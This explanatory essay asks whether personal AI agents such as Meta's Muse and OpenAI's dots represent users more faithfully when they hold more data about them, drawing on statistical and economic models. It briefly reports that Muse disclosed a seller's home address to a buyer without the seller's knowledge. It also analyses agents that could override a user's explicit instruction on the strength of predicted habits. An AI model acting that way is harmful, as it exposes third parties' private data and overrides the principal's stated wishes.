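# Do personal AI agents serve users better when they hold more data about them?

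## What it means for an agent to represent someone well

A personal AI agent is a system, running on a large language model, that takes actions or makes choices on behalf of one person, called its principal, a term from law and economics for anyone who has another act in their place. A chatbot answers a question or drafts some text and leaves the rest to the user, while an agent can in theory do the whole job. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives an example in which the agent receives a message from a coworker, figures out what its user might want to say, and sends the reply. Figuring out what the user wants to say is the hard step because the coworker's message doesn't contain it. The agent has to rely on other information, and it has far more of it for some users than for others. The question is whether agents represent users more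 faithfully when they hold more data about them.

### What the products can see

Meta and OpenAI both introduced agents for the general public in September 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI announced its dots on 29 September. Both products keep working after the user closes the app. According to Meta (2026), Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, and it checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. Most of what it does is free. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, a figure given by Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Dots began on OpenAI's more expensive plans and reached the $20-a-month Plus plan in December, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Plus subscribers in the US can now also approve purchases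 inside ChatGPT, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

Agents need data to do this work. Mail and calendar are the obvious sources, and SiliconANGLE adds financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps for Muse, which is far more than Facebook or Instagram can access. Agents can also use past purchases and old conversations. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory". Muse also retains details that a person mentioned only once, and it can turn a recipe video the person saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

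The user decides how much of this an agent gets. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new dot could reach only its own virtual computer and asked for each further tool when a task called for it. Muse's users decide whether it may only read their mail or also send it, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) notes that they can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Two users of the same product can therefore give it very different access to their lives. A user is data-rich when the agent holds a lot of information relevant to the decision at hand, and data-sparse when it holds little.

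OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of ChatGPT's memory system, shows two answers to the same request for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, the model proposed the waterfront, the street-food halls and perhaps a beach. With memory of a user who likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped seating, it proposed a day at the wildlife parks and moved the food halls down the list. This is one example, chosen by OpenAI. It shows that memory can greatly change the answer to the same request, but not that the traveller had a better trip.

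Ortutay reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) flatly states the usual assumption about how agents gain such understanding, which is that they "perform better the more they know about a user". If both are right, everyone will get an agent, but people whose agents know more about them will get much better ones.

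### The advocate that bargains for you

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes here in a personal capacity, offers the most ambitious version of the hope in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private deal if bargaining were easy. Normally people can't easily find each other, state exact terms and enforce the result, so governments make blunt rules. Krier proposes that agents could do the bargaining. Each person would have a "personal advocate", a "fiduciary extension of yourself", which builds a model of that person's values and circumstances over many conversations. Krier grants that the model would never be perfect, and that it should change as the person changes.

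The examples are very detailed. Your agent has a record that you'll tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or that you'd share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the journey. If your child has asthma, your agent broadcasts a high price for diesel trucks to enter your street, and a delivery company's agent decides whether to pay it or send the truck another way.

Now suppose an asthmatic child lives on each of two streets, but only one family's agent has the medical information. The other family's agent broadcasts an ordinary price, so the truck takes that family's street. The family whose agent had less information breathes the fumes, even though all the software worked as designed.

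More exactly, suppose *v* is the smallest payment the principal would accept, on reflection, for some nuisance, and *v̂* is the agent's estimate of *v*. The agent accepts a take-it-or-leave-it offer *p* whenever *p* ≥ *v̂*.

- If *v̂* ≤ *p* < *v*, the agent sells too cheaply and the principal loses *v* − *p*.
- If *v* ≤ *p* < *v̂*, the agent turns down a good deal and the principal forgoes *p* − *v*.
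- Otherwise the error changes nothing.

Say a bar offers its neighbours $60 each to accept music on Sunday nights. One neighbour would need $100 to make up for the noise, but her agent has no history for her and assumes the $40 that people on the street typically want. It accepts, leaving her $40 worse off. If she needed only $40 and the agent assumed $100, it would refuse the offer and she would miss out on a $20 gain. Because both kinds of error harm users, an agent whose estimates are right on average can still serve them badly.

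Krier does discuss inequality, but mostly in terms of wealth and the cost of running an agent. Krier compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than yours, and would have governments or charities pay for basic agents so that poorer people don't go without. Neither point applies to the two families above, who could own the same agent and pay the same price for it. Krier also expects competition to weed out disloyal agents, since users can switch very easily. That seems doubtful if much of an agent's value comes from what it has gathered about its user over the years, because a user who leaves would have to start again unless the record can move too.

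### Four things "better aligned" can mean

So far "serving someone well" has meant several different things, and a single errand is enough to distinguish them. Ana lives in Amsterdam and tells her agent, "Book me the cheapest flight to Vienna on Friday." One flight leaves at dawn, has a connection and costs €90. A direct flight at noon costs €130. A direct evening flight, with the airline she nearly always uses, costs €210. There is also a night train for €110. Ana has been saying for a year that she wants to fly less, and she would take the train if someone reminded her of it and gave her ten minutes to think. That Friday, the dawn flight runs late and its passengers miss their connection, and a strike grounds the evening flight.

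| What "better aligned" means | What it favours | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting Ana's answer | The evening flight, which she would pick from a list out of habit | Show her the list and see |
| Obeying her stated instruction | The dawn flight | Compare the booking with her words |
| Getting a good outcome | The noon flight, as it turned out | Wait until the trip is over |
| Serving what she would endorse on reflection | The night train | Give her the facts and time to think |

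These depend on personal data to very different degrees. Obeying the instruction takes almost none, since an agent that knew nothing about Ana could find the €90 fare. The outcome depends on skill at searching and, here, mostly on luck, so an agent with little data about its user might easily do better on a given day than one with a lot. A long history should help most with prediction. Prediction is also much easier to measure than reflection, because a researcher only needs to compare the guess with the person's actual answer. That ease is a reason to treat the evidence carefully, because a good prediction score is, by itself, only weak evidence that Ana would thank the agent.

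Fidelity is how closely the agent's choice matches what the principal asked for or would choose on reflection. These conflict in Ana's case, because she asked for the dawn flight but on reflection would choose the night train. An agent that bought the train ticket without telling her would be overriding a clear instruction because of a theory about her. The faithful course is probably to mention the train and let her decide, which takes her a few seconds. Booking the evening flight because the agent predicts she'd click on it would not be faithful, since she didn't ask for that flight and wouldn't choose it on reflection.

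More data wouldn't remove this conflict. Krier encounters it in the endowment effect, the tendency to demand far more for giving something up than one would pay to get it. Krier leaves open the design question of whether an agent should preserve this tendency when it bargains or correct for it. Two agents with identical, complete records of the same person could choose differently and strike different deals.

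OpenAI's own memory tests check whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows known preferences and constraints, and keeps up with the passage of time. These are sensible goals for a memory system, but a model could meet all of them and still put Ana on the evening flight.

### A lot of data, or the right data

Users' files differ in relevance as well as size. Suppose Ana's mailbox holds nine bookings with her usual airline, all paid for by her employer. They are good evidence of company travel policy but poor evidence of how she spends her own money. One sentence from her ("I'm paying for this one myself") would be more useful than the nine receipts. Because relevance depends on the decision, the same user can be data-rich for choosing a restaurant and data-sparse for choosing a doctor. In OpenAI's Singapore demonstration, the answer that used all the memories still ended by asking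 for the user's exact free dates and whether the hotel was already fixed. The itinerary depended on these facts, which the long history of likes and dislikes did not include.

Data can also be wrong, often because it is out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for take-out that is still open tonight and gets a list of places in Singapore, because the stored memory dates from a trip that has since ended. The memory did harm here, because without it the assistant would have had to ask where the user was or find out some other way.

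Personal data also differs by source. Users provide some of it on purpose, and the system collects some from traces they leave while doing something else. When ChatGPT's memory began in 2024, it used the first kind, saving a note when it got a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip in July. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on past chats without anyone asking it to. OpenAI distinguishes between instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), stated preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, such as a wish for local suggestions inferred from a user's home near San Francisco.

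Neither what people say about themselves nor the traces they leave is simply the better source. What people say is deliberate and usually clear, but there isn't much of it, and it goes stale. It can also be aspirational, as when Ana says she wants to fly less but keeps flying. Traces are plentiful but ambiguous. A person may save a recipe video to cook the dish, send it to a friend, or laugh at it, and the saved file looks the same each time. Letting users inspect what the agent has concluded about them helps somewhat. ChatGPT has a summary of its memories that users can correct, and Muse's users can tell it to forget specific things. A guess that the user has read and not corrected deserves more trust than one nobody has looked at, though it's hard to say how many people look.

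### Four links in the argument

The worry that alignment will be unequal across users depends on four claims all being true, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

1. More data gives better prediction. This fails where people are so alike that a sensible default does the job, or where the additional records are like Ana's business trips. It may also hold only up to a point, with the first few facts doing most of the work.

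2. Better prediction gives more faithful action. An agent might foresee Ana's habits exactly and use them to override her instruction. It might also have a fact right and misuse it, as when Muse, in a case Grantham-Philips reports, gave a seller's home address to a buyer without the seller's knowledge.

3. Differences in fidelity give unequal outcomes. In the bargaining example, a bad estimate did damage only when the offer fell between the estimate and the truth. Plenty of errands are forgiving in this way, and if the agent asks a data-sparse user one good question, that user may end up level with everyone else for the price of answering it.

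4. Some groups are systematically data-rich. If every new user had a thin file for a month and then caught up, the gap would be a nuisance that everyone takes a turn at. It becomes a matter of fairness if the thin files stay thin and belong mostly to the same kinds of people: those who can't spare $20 a month, who share a phone with the family, who do their business in person and in cash, or who looked at the request to read their mail and said no.

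## What statistical and economic theory predicts

Suppose Ana's agent orders her taxis to the airport and has to guess how early she likes to arrive. The average user likes to arrive two hours before departure, and preferences vary around that average with variance *T*. Ana's past trips are noisy evidence of her preference, because traffic, a queue or a nervous travelling companion can change when she arrives. This noise has variance *S*. Before the agent has seen any of her trips, its best guess is two hours. That guess and the assumed variance *T* make up its prior.

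### An estimate that starts from other people

After *n* trips, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average of Ana's own record and the population's:

estimate = *w* × (Ana's average) + (1 − *w*) × (population average), where *w* = *nT*/(*S* + *nT*)

LSHTM's *Calculating the posterior for the mean of a Normal distribution*, a teaching text from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, has the derivation for the case where both tastes and noise follow a normal distribution. The idea is that precision, which is one divided by variance, adds up. The prior supplies 1/*T* and each trip supplies another 1/*S*, so the total is 1/*T* + *n*/*S*. Turning that back into a variance gives the expected squared error:

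error = *TS*/(*S* + *nT*)

Shrinkage means pulling the agent's estimate for Ana towards other people's average. The agent shrinks the estimate a lot when it has data on few of her trips, and hardly at all when it has data on many.

Suppose one unit is half an hour, *T* = 1 and *S* = 4. A typical user's taste is then about half an hour from the average, and a single trip typically differs from the user's taste by about an hour. With 0, 1, 4, 16 and 36 trips on file, the error is 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so a user with four trips has five times the error of a user with 36. But returns diminish quickly. The first four trips remove half of the original error, while the last 20 remove a tenth of it. If both users take another 20 trips, the gap between them falls from 0.4 to about 0.08.

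The size of the gap depends on *S*/*T*, the ratio of the noise in the evidence to the variation between people. If people were nearly alike, with *T* = 0.1, an agent with no data would have an error of only 0.1, which took 36 trips to reach in the earlier example. Clear evidence also narrows the gap. If Ana tells the agent how early she likes to arrive, and her statement has a noise variance of 0.1, the error falls to 0.09. The *n* in the formula counts only relevant observations of a given quality, so a large file of data about a user can have a small *n*.

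### Who bears the error

These figures are averages over everyone, and they hide large differences between people. For a user whose taste lies a distance *d* from the population average, the expected squared error is

(1 − *w*)²*d*² + *w*²*S*/*n*

The first part comes from shrinking the user towards an average that doesn't fit. The second comes from noise in the user's own record.

| Trips on file | Error averaged over all users | User exactly at the average | User two standard deviations away |
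| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Suppose Ana likes to arrive three hours early, two standard deviations above the average of two hours. With four trips on file, the agent gives equal weight to her record and to everyone else's, so on average it aims for two and a half hours, and she arrives half an hour later than she'd like. With 36 trips, it aims for two hours and 54 minutes. A user who likes exactly two hours gains nothing from the first few records, because the agent's guess was already right and noisy trips can only move it away. This user's error rises until the fourth trip and then falls. Sparse data hurt unusual people most, and in this model they also gain most from a longer history. Researchers can check this prediction by simulating real individuals.

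An agent could use each user's record without shrinking it toward the average. With four trips, every user would then have the same error, 1.0. Shrinkage halves the average error, cutting the typical user's to 0.25 but raising Ana's to 1.25. It increases the error for users more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, roughly one in twelve. Serving users accurately on average therefore conflicts with serving them equally.

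In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that when someone estimates at least four quantities together, shrinking the estimates towards their common average lowers the total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. The theorem covers only the total, so individual estimates can get worse. Bradley Efron's *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* warns of a "tyranny of the majority" over unusual cases. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, by Efron and Trevor Hastie, illustrates this with the batting averages of 18 baseball players. In 1,000 simulations of the start of the season, shrinkage gave better estimates for 14 players and worse ones for the two best and two worst hitters. The estimates for Roberto Clemente, whose true average was .346, worsened most. Their typical error rose from .049 to .077, and all 1,000 of the shrunken estimates were too low.

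A partial remedy is to cap the shrinkage, so that the estimate stays within a fixed distance of the person's own record. With a cap of one standard deviation of the noise, Clemente's typical error falls to .056. In a similar baseball example, Efron calculates that the cap loses only about 10% of the overall benefit of shrinking. A cap can't help a user with no record.

Efron and Hastie also ask which others should inform an estimate. A baseball fan would have known that Clemente had been a leading hitter for years and wouldn't have pooled him with 17 ordinary players. The same question arises for personal agents, which have little choice about pooling. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), a test bed for personalized language models, argues that one user gives too little feedback for a system to explore the huge range of possible responses, so the system has to learn from earlier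 users with similar tastes. If those earlier users are mostly business travellers, a parent with three small children is unusual among them, and so is every other parent in the same position. A group that supplies little data can therefore have a bad prior as well as little data on each member.

The assumed spread matters as much as the assumed average. Suppose the agent has learned from a narrow set of people and estimates *T* as 0.25 when it is really 1. With four trips on file, it gives Ana's record a weight of only one fifth. Her error rises from 1.25 to 2.60, while that of a perfectly average user falls from 0.25 to 0.04. In product tests with typical users, this mistake would look like an improvement.

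### From a wrong estimate to a wrong choice

An agent can book a taxi for any minute, so every error in its estimate changes the pickup time. Most errands offer only a few fixed options, so many errors don't change which one the agent picks, as in the bargaining example.

Suppose there are only two airport buses, and Ana should take the early one if she likes to arrive more than two hours ahead. An agent with no data picks the wrong bus for half of all users. With four trips on file it is wrong for 25% of them, and with 36 trips for 10%. Most of these mistakes do little harm, because they mainly affect people who barely care which bus they take. If the benefit of the right bus grows in proportion to how far a user's preferred arrival time is from two hours ahead, four trips capture 71% of the benefit of perfect knowledge and 36 trips capture 95%. This gap is much smaller than the fivefold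 difference in squared error.

Now suppose the early bus suits only people who want more than three hours, about one user in 44. An agent that knows nothing about anyone can choose the default and be right for 98% of people. But for a user who wants three and a quarter hours, an agent with data on four of her trips chooses the early bus only 7% of the time. With data on 36 trips, it does so 80% of the time. An agent can therefore have a high overall success rate and still fail almost every time for the few people who want something rare.

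Agents' mistakes can harm individual users without distorting market prices. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that shop for people whose preferences they know imperfectly. Prices can still reflect what people want if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But each buyer gets the wrong basket of goods, so accurate prices wouldn't show that agents serve their users well. A bias shared by many agents, such as a tilt towards one marketplace, would distort prices too.

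### When more records don't help

The error formula assumes that the noise in each record is independent. Suppose instead that Ana's employer orders all her taxis, based on its own idea of when people should leave. This shifts every trip in the same direction, so averaging the trips can't remove the error. If the variance of this shared error is 1, then even with unlimited trips, an agent that accounts for it can't get its own error below 0.5, the level it would reach with four trips Ana ordered herself. An agent that treats the company's taxis as independent evidence of her taste ends up with an error of 1, the same as with no data, yet assigns high confidence to its answer.

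Changed preferences can do more damage. Suppose Ana has had a child since those trips, and how early she likes to arrive is now unrelated to what she preferred before. An agent that still relies on 36 old trips has an expected squared error of 1.9, nearly twice that of an agent with no record of her. A longer history makes the error worse here, since it would be only 1.5 with four old trips. If the agent doesn't know that anything has changed, old records reduce its expected error only when the correlation between the old and present preferences is above one half.

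In theory, an agent that understood exactly how its data came about could never expect to do worse by having more of them. It would give irrelevant records no weight, for example. Extra records do harm only when the agent misjudges what they mean. This is limited reassurance, because it is hard to judge which of 10,000 emails bear on a taxi booking.

### When users choose how much to tell

In the models so far, the user is passive and the agent has whatever records happen to exist. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses nearly the same normal model but lets each person decide how much to tell the AI. Telling it more makes the output fit better but takes effort. A person can also do the task alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

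People sort themselves into as many as three groups. Those with common tastes accept the default without explaining their preferences. Those with less common tastes explain themselves, and explain more the further they are from the average. The most unusual may give up on the AI and do the work themselves. The worst fit therefore goes to people at the edge of the group that accepts the default. In one of the paper's illustrations, where the standard deviation of tastes and the burden of communicating are both 1, the 61% of people within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average accept the default. A user at that boundary has a squared error of 0.75, compared with about 0.36 for a user two standard deviations from the average.

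The unusual user still does worse overall, as she always does in the earlier table, because getting the better fit takes her more effort. That effort adds 0.76 to her loss, for a total of 1.12, and Castro and colleagues prove that total loss never falls as people become more unusual. A study that measured only how well the output matched each person's taste would miss the loss from effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, similarly expect people to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them.

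Castro and colleagues also examine an AI whose prior leaves out uncommon tastes. Almost all of the loss falls on people with those tastes. People with common tastes barely gain, since they would have accepted the default anyway.

The model assumes that users know their own preferences, know what the AI will do by default, and all find it equally hard to explain what they want. The model includes no stored history, so no user starts out with a lot of data on file. If explaining is harder for some people, because they are short of time or write in a second language, they will settle for the default more often. An agent with a long record of its user reduces the need to explain, which presumably helps people with unusual tastes most.

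### Noisy copies of people

People looking for a spouse or a business partner care about many traits at once. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models what happens when software searches for them. Each personality is a point in a space with *k* dimensions, one for each trait, and people are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. Each person has an AI clone, which is a copy of their point with random error of variance *σ*² added to every trait. A searcher at the centre of the ball wants to find the nearest person.

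Liang compares two ways of searching for a match. In person, the searcher meets a few random people, sees exactly how compatible each one is, and picks the best. On a platform, the searcher's clone meets any number of other clones, and the searcher gets the person whose clone seemed most compatible. The platform offers far more candidates, but a clone can look like a good match only because of an error.

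With an unlimited pool of clones, some clone will match the searcher's clone perfectly, but the person it represents will still be some distance from the searcher. In-person search has no such minimum distance, so some finite number of meetings always gives a better match than unlimited search among clones. That number is 17 when one trait matters and *σ* is 0.05, and two when *k* is large enough.

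This happens because nearly everyone is far from everyone else in a space with many dimensions. With *k* dimensions, a random person is at an expected distance of *k*/(*k* + 1), which approaches 1 as *k* grows. Picking the better of two people improves on this by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*. The improvement from a perfect clone match shrinks faster, so it eventually becomes smaller than the improvement from picking the better of two people.

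Liang's simulations, with *σ*² = 0.05 and 10,000 candidates on the platform, show how much depends on the number of traits.

| Traits that matter | Better of two people met in person | Best of 10,000 clones | One random person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.366 | 0.909 |
| 50 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.980 |
| 150 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 | 0.9934 |
| 1,000 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |

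Clones win easily at 10 traits. They lose from about 150 traits, but by then all three methods do badly and differ only in the fourth decimal place. The theorem shows which method wins, but very little about how much the difference matters.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption about error. Hadfield and Koh correctly summarize the result as holding for "even small representation errors", but in this model an error that is small for one trait becomes large relative to the differences between people as traits are added. The ball keeps the same radius, so people differ less on each trait, while the clone's error on each trait stays the same. At 150 traits, the variance of the error is about 7.6 times the variance of the trait itself. In terms of the taxi example, *S*/*T* is 7.6, so the clone is worse evidence about each trait than a single trip was about Ana's taste. The result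 wouldn't apply if a few core traits predicted the rest, or if only a few mattered. Liang cites studies of romantic compatibility that suggest people can't be simplified in this way, but booking a taxi is surely closer to the top of the table.

Liang also models a platform where half the people are data-rich and have accurate clones, and the other half are data-poor and have noisier ones. The two groups are otherwise identical, so each should supply the best match half the time, but in a large population the data-rich group supplies it more often. If the error variance is 0.05 for the data-rich and 0.15 for the data-poor, Liang's formula implies that a data-rich searcher's match is also data-rich 52% of the time with two traits, 84% with ten, and 99% with twenty. This is because two noisy clones are less likely to have similar traits, even when the people they represent would get on very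 well.

The data-poor people in Liang's model lose out because other people's software passes them over, whereas Ana is harmed because her own agent misjudges her. Searchers benefit from passing over data-poor people, since a close match with an accurate clone is more trustworthy, so competition for users wouldn't push a platform to fix the problem.

Liang's model fixes the amount of data in advance. Clones don't learn, ask questions or shrink towards an average, and the platform ranks them without allowing for how noisy each one is. The person the searcher chooses can't refuse. The result about unequal data is probably best read as a warning about systems that screen many people by their profiles.

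### Competing providers

In all of these models, the software is meant to serve its user, but the companies that supply it may have other aims. Krier's answer was that competition would eliminate disloyal agents. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) formalizes a version of that idea for a single user, and *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users who want different things.

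In their game, each provider first commits to a policy for how its model will converse. Each user then picks the provider whose model helps them most, talks to that model, and makes a decision that affects both the user and the providers. Providers can set a different policy for each user in the personalized game, but must use a single policy for everyone in the anonymous game.

The main condition, Weak Market Alignment, is that each provider's interests split into a separate part for each user, and that some weighted sum of the providers' parts for a given user, with no negative weights, matches what that user wants. No provider needs to share any user's goals. For example, a traveller who cares about price and comfort could face one provider that earns more from cheap fares and another that earns more from comfortable seats, so that the two providers' interests together cover hers.

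Under this condition, every user in the personalized game does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own policies. The proof is by contradiction. If some user did worse, any of the relevant providers could win her over by offering her the ideal policy, without changing anything for its other users. In equilibrium, none of them would gain from this, so the ideal policy cannot improve any provider's part of the mixture. But the mixture is what she wants, so the ideal policy can't be better for her either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse.

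Under the same condition, the anonymous game can leave users much worse off than they could be. Suppose two users each have to pick the right one of 20 options. A correct choice is worth 1 to them, a wrong one 0, and abstaining 0.1. Both providers know the answer. Provider A gets ¼ if the first user is correct and ¾ if the second abstains, and provider B's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If A tells everyone the answer, it gets ¼. If both providers stay silent, both users abstain and A gets ¾. So both providers stay silent, and each user gets 0.1. With personalized policies, A would inform the first user, B would inform the second, and each user would get 1.

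Collina and colleagues also test the condition on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model did. Some groups were harder to match, with errors 5–20% above the average for their category. The models weren't competing for anyone, so this tests the condition but not whether competition works as the theorem claims.

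The theorem's guarantee may not extend to users whom providers know little about. In the personalized game, a provider can work out the ideal policy for each user, which assumes that it knows what each of them wants. A provider that knows nothing about a new user can't tailor anything, so that user's position looks more like the anonymous game, where the guarantee fails. This is only an extrapolation, because the paper doesn't model a market in which some users are known and others aren't. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a user will benefit from data that only one company holds, such as ten years of her history, because its ideal provider uses only information that all the relevant providers share.

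Collina and colleagues describe a way to restore personalization in the anonymous game. Under a stricter condition on the providers' interests, a provider can use the first round of conversation to ask users which type they are, then follow the best policy for that type. The question takes up one round of conversation, and users gain nothing by lying. The method works because everyone in the model knows exactly what they want and can state it in a single message.

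## Tacit knowledge and preferences that do not exist until they are needed

People often can't tell an agent everything they want, because they can't put some of it into words and haven't worked out the rest yet. An agent with ten years of a user's mail might infer the preferences she can't express from what she does. The archive seems less likely to help with preferences she hasn't formed yet, because they wouldn't be in it.

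### What people know but can't say

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", now the usual slogan for the first problem. His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), sets out the argument. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she may even have a completely wrong idea of how she does it. According to Polanyi, she attends to the ride and merely relies on the many small movements that make it up. If she turned her attention to the movements, she would wobble.

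Recognition works the same way. Any description of a friend would fit millions of strangers, yet we can recognize the friend at a glance. Polanyi mentions the spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only when shown a film of him walking.

This claim about tacit knowledge is narrower than people sometimes make it. It is only about what a person can put into words, and the cyclist still shows her knowledge every time she stays upright. Polanyi was also writing about skills and recognition, but the claim extends easily to wants. Someone looking for a flat may recognise the right one when she walks in and still be unable to write a search filter that would find it.

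*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), which argues against central economic planning, makes a different claim, about who holds knowledge. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half-empty. It is scattered among millions of people, as is knowledge of how much each person's aims matter to them. It can't reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. It also goes out of date, since for Hayek economic problems arise only when something changes. He concludes that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

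Hayek's objection that statistics lump different cases together mostly doesn't apply to a personal agent, which can read one user's mail and keep the details that a statistician would average away. It does apply when the agent has little data about a user and so moves its estimate of her preferences towards other people's average.

The point about change does apply. If Ana's child woke with a fever this morning, the agent can't infer from ten years of flight bookings that she'd rather not travel today, though it might from a message she has just sent to the school. The agent needs recent information or has to ask her, and a longer history helps little.

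### Moving the problem to the agent

The economist Lynne Kiesling, the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin argue that AI agents relocate Hayek's problem "into principal–agent relationships" rather than solve it, as Kiesling puts it on the blog Knowledge Problem. Kiesling's example is a household whose agent buys electricity overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heating. The family wakes to a charged car and a lower bill, then wonders exactly what the agent did and why.

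The agent needed information about when the family would want the car and how cold a bedroom they would put up with. According to Kiesling, the owner enters some of that information as settings, and the model infers some. The rest surfaces only when the owner sees the result and thinks, "That's not what I meant". People discover their preferences partly by seeing outcomes, so even the most careful settings could not have captured everything beforehand.

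This is an argument rather than a measurement, and its first half is stronger than its second. It is hard to deny that the problem moves. Kiesling also holds that better models won't eliminate it, because people themselves can notice and articulate only so much. But a problem can shrink when it moves. If the owner has overridden the charging schedule on six Fridays in a row, the agent can adjust without her having to say anything. How much the problem shrinks depends on how much agents can learn from what people write and do.

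### A form or a paragraph

People sometimes seem unable to say what they want because the form has no box for it. In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas simulate a market in which customers look for contractors. Each customer has hidden weights on six contractor attributes, and the weights add up to one. Some jobs, such as mounting a television, fit a standard form well, while others, such as repairing a historic staircase, don't.

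The platform estimates a customer's weights either from a form, which covers only a few coarse priorities, or from free text. Krishnan and Imas then score each match by the customer's true weights, minus the cost of searching. Free text consistently gave better matches. Most of the gain came from the language model extracting more from the same messy text than a rule-based program could, rather than from the AI's follow-up questions, which they had expected to matter most. They add that their prompts may not have made the best use of the questions.

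This is encouraging for users with little data about them, who can write a paragraph in a few minutes. An experiment with real people by Ben Manning, Gili Rusak and John Horton, described in Strange Loop Canon, also offers some support. Participants wrote a few paragraphs about what they wanted in a job, then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the lists grew, people tired and their choices became unstable. A model working from their paragraphs handled long lists much better.

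But the simulation leaves out the harder problem. Its customers are programs whose preferences are six numbers, so there is always something definite to extract. Krishnan and Imas added noise to these preferences, and moderate amounts made little difference, but a customer with noisy weights still has roughly defined preferences. Better knowledge of customers also didn't protect the market from congestion. When everyone had an agent, providers' response rates fell from 48% to 2% and net welfare dropped by 88%, until the simulation introduced prices.

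### Watching instead of asking

If people can't say what they want, an agent could watch what they do. Motion studies do this by breaking a skilled performance down into its movements. They can identify some of the elementary acts, but Polanyi thought them "always incomplete", since nobody can acquire a skill just by learning its fragments. That seems right about learning to cycle, but an agent only has to predict what its user would choose, without acquiring her skills or tastes. Software can learn to recognize a face from examples without anyone writing down the rule. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker obstacle to agents than it was to anyone who had to rely on questionnaires.

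A more serious difficulty is that the same behaviour can have different motives, as with the saved recipe video. If a student gets a chatbot to write her homework, an agent that repeats the pattern will write the next assignment too, even if she cares about the subject and was only short of time. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) presents a system that tries to infer the reasons. It takes screenshots of a person's computer, which a language model turns into written observations. A second model groups each day's observations, proposes a motive for each group, and then looks for patterns among the motives across days. One observation can support several motives. A morning of administrative work suggests overcommitment if the person has just volunteered for more of it, and procrastination if several urgent tasks are unfinished.

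Nine participants recorded their screens for at least four days. They then gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to +3, to statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that keeps closer to the facts. The new system averaged 1.17 for revealing who they were and not just what they did, compared with −0.37 for the older one. It scored a little lower on accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but that difference could be due to chance. In a second group, one person said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the system's conclusions. Another knew that he checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and his peers' salaries, but hadn't connected the three until the system inferred that he judged himself by external measures.

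So software can find things in people's behaviour that they haven't put into words, though the ratings probably overstate how well it does so. Zhao and colleagues count as accurate the insight that a participant pursues many commitments without a clear focus, but that would fit many university students. They compared the insights with drier statements about the same person, not with equally deep statements about someone else, so the ratings can't show how much of the depth was specific to that person.

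The system also made mistakes. It treated one man's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research, which left him wondering whether his life was in disarray. Another participant found that several insights described what she was like during spring break. A longer record would help with the second mistake but wouldn't obviously help with the first, because the system had the facts right and made a value judgment that the man didn't share.

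Zhao and colleagues then gave the insights to an agent called Dawn and compared its proposals with those of an agent that had only the relevant facts about each task. Asked to help with a project report, the ordinary agent offered an outline. Dawn proposed breaking the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, because one of its insights was that the user switched between apps when her work felt uncertain. Twelve participants rated 140 proposals. Dawn's scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, against 3.84 for the ordinary agent's, and both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These scores are for the plans alone. When the agents carried out a sample of the plans, they finished 72% of them and on average did them slightly badly.

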